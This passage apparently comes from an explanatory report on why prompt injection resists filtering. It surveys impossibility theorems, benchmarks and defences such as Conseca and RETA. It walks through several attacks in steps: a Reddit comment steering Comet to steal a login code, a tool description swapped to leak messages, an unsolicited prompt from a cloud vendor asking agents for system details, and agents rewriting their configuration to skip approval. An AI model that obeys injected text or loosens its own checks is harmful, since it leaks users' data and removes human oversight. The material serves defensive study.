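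The words "there exist a model" limit the theorem. The researchers construct a model that looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys what it finds, and they concede that this behaviour is contrived. The theorem does not show that any commercial model behaves this way. They reply that an outside company without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works with any model, so one bad model is enough to rule out such a guarantee. They also point out that contrived flaws sometimes become real ones. In 2016, a thief stole more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a weakness that had seemed only theoretical. Still, the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem, which rules out a filter that is safe with every model but leaves open whether a filter could be safe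 with a particular one.

"Much faster" is also a stronger condition than it sounds. If the model takes about *t* steps, the formal theorem covers filters whose running time is small compared with *t*^ε, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took far fewer than a thousand steps. The final version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), gives Meta's Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, as an example of a filter much smaller than leading models. But even if a model is a hundred times the size of its filter, the gap might be too small for the theorem to apply.

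Much simpler disguises already get past some filters. In a small test, the researchers raised the share of jailbreak prompts that passed an older version of Llama Guard from 34 per cent to between 66 and 88 per cent. Quanta Magazine reports a follow-up study in which disguised requests got past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Its lead author, Jaiden Fairoze, said the team "didn't really use any actual cryptography". These results make it more plausible that a gap in ability between filter and model matters in practice, but they are not instances of the theorem, because a better filter could undo a simple disguise without becoming as large as the model.

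Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check the model's output, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when harm is very hard to judge, as with a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. That exception matters for agents, because a short program can check whether an email is going to an address outside the company.

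The paper concludes that filtering requires about as much computing power as the model, along with access to its weights and architecture. The theorem about prompts would not apply to a filter with that much computing power, but the filter would still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

### A filter that rewrites prompts

A filter can rewrite a dangerous prompt into a safe one instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on such filters that does not depend on computing power. They give each prompt a risk score and call it safe if the score is below a set threshold. A filter is continuous if small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to its rewritten version. It preserves utility if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and it is complete if everything it passes to the model is safe.

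No filter can have all three properties if the prompts include both safe and unsafe ones and form a connected space, meaning one without gaps. In the simplest case, the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's risk equals its position, and the limit is 0.5. To preserve utility, the filter has to leave every point below 0.5 where it is, including points arbitrarily close to 0.5. If it moved 0.5 to, say, 0.3, it would not be continuous, because prompts just below 0.5 would stay near 0.5. It therefore has to leave 0.5 where it is too. But the risk there is 0.5, which is not below the limit, so the filter is not complete.

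The table compares a continuous filter, which reflects everything above 0.5 back across the limit, with one that sends every unsafe prompt to 0.

| Prompt and its risk | After the continuous filter | After the filter that jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | **0.50** | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The continuous filter makes every prompt above 0.5 safe and fails only on the borderline prompt, which stays at the limit. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this failure may be harmless. If the operator sets the limit cautiously, a borderline prompt might get nothing worse than a polite refusal.

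They also prove stronger results under further conditions. Suppose that risk changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and that the filter stretches the distance between any two prompts by a factor of at most *K*. Then a prompt at distance *d* from the unchanged borderline prompt satisfies

risk after filtering ≥ limit − *L* × *K* × *d*

In the example, *L* and *K* are both 1, so no such filter can bring the prompt at 0.6 below 0.4. That is a safe score, but not by a wide margin. For some prompts to remain clearly unsafe, risk has to rise steeply enough to outpace the filter:

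*G* > ℓ × (*K* + 1)

*G* is how steeply risk rises on the unsafe side of the limit, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which risk changes along the paths on which the filter moves prompts. In the example, *G*, ℓ and *K* are all 1, so the condition would require 1 to be greater than 2, and this result does not apply.

### Do real filters meet these conditions?

The proof-checking program Lean has verified the mathematics, so the argument is about whether real prompts and filters satisfy the assumptions.

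Text is discrete, so no prompt lies between two prompts that differ by a single token, and a filter can treat those two differently without any intermediate case. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured risks, and that the theorem then applies to the surface. That is true, but the point where the surface meets the limit may not correspond to any text an attacker could send.

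They therefore prove a separate result for finite sets, which needs no continuity. A filter that preserves utility leaves safe prompts unchanged. If it rewrites an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *s*, it outputs *s* for both *u* and *s*. To make every output safe, the filter must merge different prompts in this way. If it keeps all prompts distinct, every unsafe prompt remains unsafe after filtering.

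This version is much less alarming than the continuous one. If an email contains an injection, a good filter should return the same text as it would for a clean copy of that email. Bhatt and colleagues describe this merging as the way a complete defence works, not as a failure. The model's input then no longer shows whether an attack took place, so any program that logs or investigates attacks needs access to the text before the filter changes it.

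Many real filters also break the continuity condition. A detector with a threshold lets through a prompt that scores just below it and blocks one that scores just above. The paper's introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences it covers, but its statement of scope excludes blocklists, discrete classifiers and systems that reject input. It also excludes output filters, human review, training and changes to the model's architecture. That leaves only a single filter that rewrites prompts smoothly. DataFilter does rewrite its input, but it deletes whole passages, which looks more like a jump than a smooth change.

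The paper's experiment shows how much a jump can help. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how much they claimed authority. They sorted the results into a grid, where 66 of the 82 filled cells were above the limit. They then simulated filters that could move a prompt a set number of steps across the grid. One step left 55 cells unsafe, five steps left 3, and eight steps left none. Those filters were not continuous, so the results do not contradict the theorem. The results also do not provide a working defence, because moving between cells on a grid is much easier than rewriting a real prompt.

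Whether the theorem applies also depends on where the operator sets the limit. GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.5, so with the limit at 0.5 it had no unsafe prompts and the theorem did not apply. In a run with the limit at 0.3, half of the 14 filled cells were unsafe.

### When trusted and untrusted text look alike

A different kind of limit concerns the model itself. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could work out from a model's internal representation whether a passage came from a trusted source. The answer depends on the total variation distance, a standard measure that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common,

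smallest possible error rate = (1 − total variation distance) / 2

A distance of 0.98 would mean at least 1 error in 100, whatever the method. The error reaches zero only if the two kinds of passage never have the same representation. Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process both kinds through shared representations without an enforced separation. They add that some defences can still be more effective than others.

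The condition suggests that giving untrusted text a different representation could solve the problem. ASIDE does this, but models trained with it still followed some injections.

### The virus that no scanner can classify

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus. A virus here means a program that can infect other programs by adding a possibly altered copy of itself to them.

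Suppose a perfect detector *D* existed. A programmer could then write a program *C* that runs *D* on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. If *D* labels *C* a virus, *C* infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If *D* labels *C* harmless, *C* infects other programs. *D* is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist. Chess and White showed in 2000 that there is a virus that no program detects perfectly, even when the program's developers have a copy of the virus to study (described in 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology*, 2024).

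Cohen's theorem is stronger than the one about time-lock puzzles in one respect. A filter could solve the puzzle with enough time, but Cohen's detector would fail even with unlimited time. Ball and colleagues also describe work by Glukhov and colleagues (2024) that extends this kind of argument to language models, using cases in which no program can decide whether an output is harmful.

The theory of computer viruses also included the mixing of instructions and data. Cohen (1987) wrote in *Computer Viruses* that there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs, because whether information serves as one or the other depends on how the recipient interprets it. The only provably safe policy Cohen could offer was isolation, which is unacceptable to anyone who wants to use other people's work.

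Companies sold antivirus software anyway, and people found it useful. Cohen had already explained how this was possible. Somebody can build a detector for any particular virus, even though somebody can also write a virus that evades any particular detector. Defenders might therefore accept some false alarms and missed viruses to catch many others. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise argues that impossible "doesn't mean hopeless". The theorem guarantees that every detector makes mistakes on some inputs, but a detector could still be right about nearly every program people encounter.

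Evans also observes that Cohen's kind of proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a perfect check is possible in theory, but it would take far too long to be useful. Similarly, the continuous theorem doesn't cover real text, because there are gaps between prompts, but this doesn't give anyone a filter that works.

Virus detection has an impossibility theorem too, so such a theorem can't be what sets prompt injection apart from older threats. If filters do worse against injections than scanners do against viruses, the reason must be practical, such as how easily attackers can produce new wordings and how closely legitimate text resembles them.

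### Guarantees for products in use

None of these theorems gives a failure rate. They concern the worst case, so a company can't use them to work out whether its filter will miss one attack in ten or one in a million, or how much work an attacker would have to do to find one that gets through. The high success rates of adaptive attacks don't follow from the theorems either, and would be just as worrying without them.

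The theorems are more useful for judging a guarantee. If a supplier promises that a small external filter will protect any model, Ball and colleagues give a good reason not to believe it, provided that their cryptographic assumption holds and the gap in computing power is large enough. They argue for the same reason that auditors should have access to a model's weights. The theorems do not address the narrower claim that a filter blocks most known attacks on a particular model, which a buyer can test.

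A system can also avoid the question that Cohen proved unanswerable by limiting what a suspicious program can do, without first deciding whether it is a virus. Evans gives the example of sending all of a program's writes to a temporary copy of the files, which the system later destroys. This stops any infection from lasting, but it also stops useful programs from saving their work. A more selective version could allow some changes and block others, and Evans sees no theoretical reason it could not be perfect. The hard part is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to prevent it without also preventing what the user wants.

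## Why is the same text harmless in one task and harmful in another?

Suppose an email contains the sentence "please send the invoice to accounts". If the user asked an agent to summarise the inbox, the sentence is data, and the agent should report it without sending anything. If the user asked the agent to deal with the inbox, the sentence is a legitimate instruction, and the agent should send the invoice.

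A filter that reads only the email has to give the same verdict both times, so it must be wrong once. Let *q* be the share of cases in which acting on the sentence is right. Then for any rule based on the text alone,

smallest possible error rate = the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*

Suppose 1,000 agents receive the sentence and 300 of their users want the inbox dealt with. A rule that always treats the sentence as an instruction sends 700 unwanted emails, while one that always treats it as data leaves 300 jobs undone. The second rule is better but still wrong 30 per cent of the time. A larger detector or more training examples would not help, because the text is identical in all 1,000 cases.

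This limit hardly matters for some texts. A demand to post the company's passwords online is wrong in nearly every task, so *q* is close to 0 and a filter can block it with little disruption to legitimate work. Ordinary requests to send, pay, delete or install something are harder to filter.

Knowing the task helps, but it may not be enough. An agent assigned to handle the inbox should still pause before acting if the sentence comes from a stranger, or if "accounts" is an address outside the company.

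### Instructions that an agent needs

A developer can't avoid the problem by making the agent ignore every instruction in the data without breaking a lot of ordinary work. Software projects usually come with a README file that explains how to install them. A programmer who asks an agent to get a project running expects it to read that file and run the commands in it. A support ticket is itself a request, so an agent that ignored requests in tickets could not do its job. The company presumably wants the ticket to determine which order the agent looks up, but not how large a refund it may pay.

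*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such instructions. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires the agent to act on at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way. For example, the agent must enter a one-time code from the user's email before a bank will accept a payment of more than $500, and must open a link before an invitation takes effect.

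Some of the helpful messages could be mistaken for attacks. In one, a friend recommends a discount site and says to enter the email address of the user's shopping account there. In another, a friend asks for a light bulb and supplies a username and password to pay for it. In the software tasks, an error message offers the agent two ways to resolve a conflict, one of which overwrites the version already on the server.

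The benchmark combines these tasks with 28 malicious ones to make 560 attack cases. Li and colleagues put the malicious text only where an outsider could plausibly write it, such as an advertising banner on a web page. They criticise the older AgentDojo benchmark for placing an injection in the main text of a harmless person's website, where a defence cannot determine whether the owner wrote it. An instruction in a site's official controls deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review.

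The table shows how GPT-4o did with several defences. Meta-SecAlign is a separate model, trained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
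| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI blocked nearly all the attacks, but they also prevented nearly all of the agent's work because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard 2 did not disrupt the agent's work when there was no attack. When it detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed, and it still let through more than a quarter of the attacks.

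Meta-SecAlign had the best balance. Its developers trained it to ignore instructions in data, yet it completed more than half of a set of tasks that all depend on such instructions, so it must have followed some of them. That flexibility is useful, but nobody specified which instructions the model should follow, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded against it.

Newer models did well without any added defence. When there was no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7 per cent of the tasks on its own, 13.3 per cent with the PIGuard filter and none with the ProtectAI filter. When Li and colleagues attacked the unprotected model with injections written for these scenarios, 3.0 per cent succeeded. A model that sees the user's request and the whole conversation can evidently sort helpful instructions from harmful ones much better than a filter that sees one document.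 But Li and colleagues call their attacks relatively weak, so the results don't show how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

The benchmark also doesn't let agents ask the user about an ambiguous instruction, which would be a sensible response. Agents often stopped to request confirmation, for instance before using a one-time code, and this lowered their scores, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. The results therefore describe agents working unattended, and a product that can ask its user might lose less work.

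### Fixed workflows and choices made during the run

An older kind of program could process the invoice without this problem, because its code sets the order of the steps. Suppose a company's software takes each email sent to its billing address, uses a language model to extract the amount, compares it with the purchase order and queues matching invoices for approval. A malicious sentence in the email might make the model extract the wrong amount, but it can't make the software forward the company's correspondence, because the code has no step for that.

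In an agent, the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. The tasks in AgentDyn have an average of about 33 tools available and take about 7 steps. Choosing any of 33 tools at each of 7 steps gives

33^7 ≈ 42.6 billion

possible sequences, even before counting the different recipients, files and amounts. Most of these sequences are useless, and a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company" covers all of them at once. But a security team cannot review the sequences one by one, as it could review the single sequence in the billing program.

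*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) argues that handwritten rules were enough for earlier systems because those systems had limited powers in limited settings. A general-purpose agent has a new purpose with every request, so a fixed set of rules will be too strict for some requests and too loose for others.

One compromise is to let the model plan only before it reads any outside material. If the user says to pay a bill in a certain file, the agent can first work out that it must read the file and then send money. An instruction in the file then cannot add a third step. This works well on AgentDojo, where Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan during the run. On AgentDyn, the plan fails when the bank asks for a one-time code.

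Tool Filter is a defence that selects the relevant tools at the start and hides the rest. With it, GPT-4o completed only 8.3 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks when there was no attack, because the filter hid tools that became necessary later. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can approve some departures from it. With DRIFT, GPT-4o completed 30.0 per cent of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program, completed none. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, so its design may not be the only cause of that result.

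*AutoDojo* also sorted the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In 12 tasks the user does not specify the action, and in 30 the user specifies the action but leaves out a detail, such as a recipient or an amount. The other 18 requests are complete. So in 70 per cent of the tasks, the agent has to decide part of what to do after it starts work, often using material that someone else wrote.

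### What changes between one run and the next

Testers of ordinary software can repeat a request under the same conditions and expect the same behaviour. An agent's context can change even when the user types the same words, and each part of that context can change what a sentence means or whether the agent obeys it.

Retrieved documents are the most obvious source of change in an agent's context. The task "Summarise today's email" gives the agent different text every day, and anyone who knows the email address can add to it. New text can also arrive during the task. In AgentDyn, filling in a web form can cause an email with an attachment to appear in the inbox, and the agent then has to read it. A security review of one run therefore covers only the text the agent read during that run.

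The conversation history matters because users rarely repeat their instructions. A user may tell an agent in the morning to do whatever the landlord asks about the boiler. If the landlord emails that afternoon to ask when the engineer can visit, the agent should reply, although it should have treated the same email only as data the day before. The user's permission does not cover an email in the landlord's name that asks for bank details. A program that checks only the afternoon's email cannot determine whether the user gave any permission.

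In an agent's long-term memory, a line such as "send a copy of every report to this address" might be a preference the user expressed last month, or it might have come from a malicious web page, as in the attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. By the time the line takes effect, the page that supplied it is no longer in the context. If the application did not record where the line came from, the agent can't distinguish it from a real preference. Narisetty and colleagues therefore class stored memory as untrusted, along with retrieved documents, tool results and the output of other agents. That classification is safe, but an agent that refused to act on its memory would make users repeat their preferences, which memory is meant to prevent.

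An agent's tools can also change after the user approves them. Each tool has a description of what it does and how to call it, which the application places in the context, where the model reads it like any other text. Many agents get their tools from outside servers, which can supply a new description at any time. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with a tool that looked harmless when the user approved it. The server later replaced the description with one that contained hidden instructions, and the agent then used a different, trusted tool to leak the user's messages. An application can detect such a change by saving the approved description and comparing it with the current one at each start. But someone would still have to judge whether the new description is acceptable, since most legitimate updates change the description too.

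### A trusted sender with an unwelcome request

Obeying only known and verified senders isn't enough to protect an agent when the text alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. An incident at Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud computing provider, shows why.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had been using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour when ordinary queries began to fail. Some returned about 7,000 bytes of English text written for the agent. The text contained a request for the computer's login name and public internet address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's name, model, task, instructions and permitted tools.

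The developer checked whether someone had tampered with the connection. The server presented a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and the same text came back when the developer used a different program that identified itself as the official tool. These checks came from one person's computer, and another user of the forum where the developer posted could not reproduce the behaviour. But Alibaba Cloud confirmed in early December 2026 that it had sent such prompts. It said they were a measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop returning prompts as a countermeasure. The Hacker News points out that this explanation is incomplete, since the text also appeared in reply to a single request.

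The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did, but every check on the source would have passed. The developer had chosen this provider, the agent was relying on its answers, and the same server could legitimately have sent an error message telling the agent to log in again. It would not have been suspicious for the server to address an agent directly, either. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *AI Mode* describes a setting in which the command-line tool marks each request as coming from an AI agent and returns output that is easier for programs to parse. No evidence connects this setting with the incident, but such features make text written for agents a normal part of a tool's output.

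Trust in a sender usually covers some purposes and not others. A customer who relies on Alibaba Cloud to run a database has not agreed to let it collect details of a personal computer. The developer objected that the queries needed none of the information requested. An agent would have to judge what the task needed, and it could get that wrong. The response presented the information as required by the server, so an agent whose user had told it to get the queries working might have regarded sending it as part of the job.

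### Writing the rules from the user's request

Conseca, a defence that Tsai and Bagdasarian propose, tries to make that judgement systematically by creating a new set of rules for every request. A separate language model writes the rules from the request, the tool documentation and some context that the developer has chosen to trust. This model does not receive the contents of emails or files, so an injection there cannot influence it. The rules state whether the agent may use each command, what the arguments must look like and why. Ordinary code then checks every command the agent proposes. If a command breaks the rules, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

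In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread emails about work and reply to any that are urgent. The model's rules allow the agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid it to delete anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 tasks with files and email. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any rules, 12.2 under a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed rule that forbade all changes.

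They then added an email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an address at the company. The agent without rules forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. No fixed rule in the experiment blocked the same instruction under one request and allowed it under another. The evidence is thin, because it consists of one injected email and 20 tasks the researchers invented, and they call the results preliminary.

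Injected text cannot make the enforcement code ignore the rules, but a model writes those rules and can write bad ones. Alice's rules would stop the agent from answering an urgent message unless the reply had "urgent" in its subject line. They would also let it send confidential material to anyone at the company, as long as the subject line complied. Narisetty and colleagues observe that security engineers want an enforcement mechanism small enough to verify, and that a policy written by a language model is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Conseca attaches a readable reason to each rule so that people can check it, but a user who has to approve a page of rules before every task may soon stop reading them.

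Keeping untrusted text away from the rule-writing model also has a drawback. If the user says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", the model has to write the rules without knowing what the tasks are. It can write broad rules that an attacker could exploit, or narrow ones that prevent the tasks from being done. Developers can improve the rules by trusting more context, and the prototype trusts email addresses and file names. But outsiders can choose some of those too, for instance by sending an attachment that the user saves. The user's request may also contain hostile text if the user pasted in text from a web page.

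Conseca also checks each action without taking earlier ones into account, even though sending one email may be fine when sending a thousand is not.

### Training the model to check its own actions

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent's own model to make the same kind of judgement. Its method, RETA, teaches the model to compare each planned action with the user's request instead of looking for signs of an attack, because the request stays the same however the attacker words the injection.

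Before every tool call, the model writes a short piece of reasoning. In it, the model must identify anything in the latest tool output meant to divert it, and show that the planned call follows from the user's task alone. During training, a second language model judges whether the reasoning does both. The agent's model receives separate rewards for meeting these two conditions, for not carrying out the injected task, and for completing the user's task.

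Another model generates the training attacks. It earns a reward when an attack succeeds and a further reward when the attack uses a strategy unlike those already collected. The researchers added the second reward because attackers trained only to succeed kept repeating one or two tricks, and a model trained against those remained vulnerable to others.

They tested RETA on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with six kinds of adaptive attack. The table gives averages over the six.

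| Defence | Qwen: attacks that succeeded | Qwen: tasks completed under attack | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 47.1% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 65.4% | 18.8% | 40.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 5.0% | 47.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 3.8% | 49.2% |

Each model was tested on 240 cases, 40 for each kind of attack. On Qwen, RETA let through substantially fewer attacks than Meta-SecAlign (7 against 30), although Meta-SecAlign completed more of the users' tasks. On Llama, the difference (9 against 12) could easily be due to chance. When there was no attack, RETA slightly lowered the share of completed tasks, from 61.9 to 60.8 per cent on Qwen and from 48.5 to 45.4 per cent on Llama.

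A separate experiment suggests that the written reasoning contributes to the result. One adaptive attack, an evolutionary search, had a success rate of 40.0 per cent against Qwen trained on examples of safe behaviour. Adding the reasoning to the same kind of training reduced the rate to 27.5 per cent, and the full method reduced it to 7.5 per cent.

The attackers may not have been very strong. They succeeded in only about a third of cases against an undefended Qwen, even though He and colleagues had selected cases where it was already known to be vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' attackers did far better against defended models.

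RETA has the model judge its own actions, and this can fail. In some of the successful attacks, the model correctly described the injected task as untrusted but then called the tool that carried it out. Nothing outside the model compared its reasoning with its action. In other cases, the model refused to use information that the user's task required, because the information had come from a tool.

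The second kind of failure comes partly from the rule itself, which requires a planned call to follow from the user's task alone. That works for "summarise my inbox", but a user who says "deal with my inbox" has not mentioned an invoice, so the decision to send one can come only from the email. A strict reading of the rule would forbid this action even though the user wants it. A looser reading would allow it but would also let the model accept anything that seems to be part of dealing with an inbox, and attackers already present their requests as steps in the user's task.

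The main tests show little about how RETA handles this conflict, because they use AgentDojo, where few tasks depend on instructions in the data. They also cover only single sessions, so they omit instructions that an attacker plants in memory for later. He and colleagues write that a fair comparison with defences such as CaMeL would need tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on untrusted material. AgentDyn comes close, but they had already used it to train RETA.

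## Why do access rights and network boundaries not stop it?

A company that cannot rely on a model's judgement can still limit what its agent can do. Operating systems, browsers and firewalls enforce such limits in ordinary code, which the wording of an email cannot override. Yet many of the attacks researchers have demonstrated passed through these controls without breaking them.

When an attack gets past a control, the control itself may be inadequate, or people may have set it too loosely. One way to tell is to check whether a stricter setting would have stopped the attack while still allowing the user's task.

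### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also saved usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it a licence to write files there.

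The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. When the compiler asked to open the file, the operating system found that it had a licence for the directory, and the notes replaced the billing records. Lecture slides on the case, the University of Texas at Austin's *Confused Deputy*, point out that the access check succeeded, because the compiler had permission to write to the billing file.

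Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. It used the company's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging notes, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. The slides attribute the problem to "ambient authority", meaning rights that a program can use for anything it does, no matter who requested it.

The licence was too broad, because it covered a whole directory when the compiler needed one file. But even if it had covered only the statistics file, a customer could still have damaged that file by naming it. Hardy also rejects giving the compiler a list of forbidden names. Someone would have to add every new sensitive file to the list, and a person with proper access might have a good reason to send output to that directory. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but soon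 found programs that needed more than two.

The classical solution ties authority to the request by using capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging notes supplies a capability for the output file. Customers have no capability for the billing file, so they cannot have the notes written there, even if they know its name.

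### An agent's request at the access check

Suppose Maya asks an email assistant to handle her customers' messages. One message, sent by a stranger, contains an injection, and the model responds with a tool call that would email a customer's contract to an outside address. The company's systems check the call before it takes effect.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The session with the list of logged-in users | Valid, because the session is Maya's |
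| Right to read | Maya's permissions with those on the contract | Granted, because she manages that customer |
| Right to send | Maya's role with the rules on outside email | Granted, because her job requires it |
| Format | The address and attachment with the mail system's rules | Well formed |

All four results are correct, and the contract still goes out. None of the checks has information about who wanted the email sent, and the tool call would look the same if Maya had asked for it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that such an agent has no credentials of its own. It works in sessions the user has already opened, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password.

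If Maya had asked only for a summary, permission to send email would have been more access than the assistant needed. But answering customers requires both reading and sending. A rule could restrict the assistant to replying to people who had emailed, but that would still let it reply to the stranger.

Hardy's solution is hard to apply inside a language model. The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and for debugging notes, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model computes the recipient and the attachment from everything in its context, so there is no line of code where a programmer could mark the request as the stranger's. Asking the model to name the source of a request is also unreliable, because the stranger's text can influence the answer.

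For this reason David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only make the confusion less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

The term describes only the model, though, not the system around it. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. A stranger can't open Maya's contracts, so an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't open them either. This rule is close to Hardy's cure, and ordinary code could enforce it without the model's cooperation, though the assistant would be somewhat less useful.

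### One agent, two websites

Browsers use the same-origin policy to separate websites by origin, which is roughly a site's address. If a user has a bank open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the policy stops the malicious page's code from reading the bank's page or its cookies, the small files that keep the user logged in. The policy governs what one site's code can do to another site, but an agent that works for the user can open both, and their text ends up in the same context.

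In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated the consequences on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. In their demonstration, a user opens a Reddit post with hidden instructions in one of its comments and asks Comet to summarise the post. Following these instructions, the agent looks up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, requests a one-time login code, reads the code in the user's Gmail, and posts the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account.

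Code from Reddit never read anything in Gmail, so the browser had no violation to block. Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" here. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), a follow-up that reported further injection flaws in the Comet and Fellou browsers, more accurately calls it "irrelevant". The policy still keeps one site's scripts away from another's data, but the agent carries the data by another route. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the general point that each tool an agent has, such as fetching a page or reading a file, moves data between zones of trust.

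Perplexity had difficulty fixing the vulnerability. Brave reported it on 25 July, and Perplexity made an initial fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability had been fixed, but after publication Brave found that the fix was still incomplete.

How much information an agent can carry between sites depends on the browser's design. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. In their attack, a page embeds content from a different site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary, the injection makes the agent include the framed content, and the agent then types the summary into a form that goes to the attacker. The theft worked on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the preconditions,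 so a successful injection could lead to the same theft there. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access to pages, which made them less capable but safer.

The attack also requires the sensitive site to allow other pages to frame it and to have lenient cookie settings. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the researchers call their Atlas demonstration a full proof of concept. The same-origin policy has no setting that covers an agent, but browser makers decide how much of each page the agent receives, and some let it receive a lot. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the same-origin policy in those browsers is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

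### Data-loss rules, allowed domains and malware scanners

Many companies use data-loss tools to search outgoing messages and uploads for recognisable material, such as card numbers or documents marked confidential. These tools work best when the material leaves in its original form, as when an agent tries to attach a folder of card numbers to an email unchanged. But an agent can also summarise a document, translate it or put it into a web address. In the Comet demonstration, the stolen secret was a one-time code, a short string that looks much like an order number. A rule strict enough to block it would also block a great deal of ordinary correspondence.

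Lists of allowed domains restrict where data can go but don't check what the data is. They fail if an attacker can use an allowed site as a relay. An employer might well allow Reddit, and in the Comet demonstration the attacker only had to read a public reply there to get the data. This weakness usually comes from a loose setting, since access to a site can be limited to reading without posting, but a list of domain names alone cannot express that limit.

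An agent may also be able to change the list. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in coding agents and other products. In some of them, injected text led the agent to rewrite its own configuration so that dangerous tools no longer needed a person's approval. That was a mistake in the set-up, because a program should not be able to edit the rules that confine it. Willison adds that vendors had left an alarming number of the flaws unfixed after 90 or 120 days.

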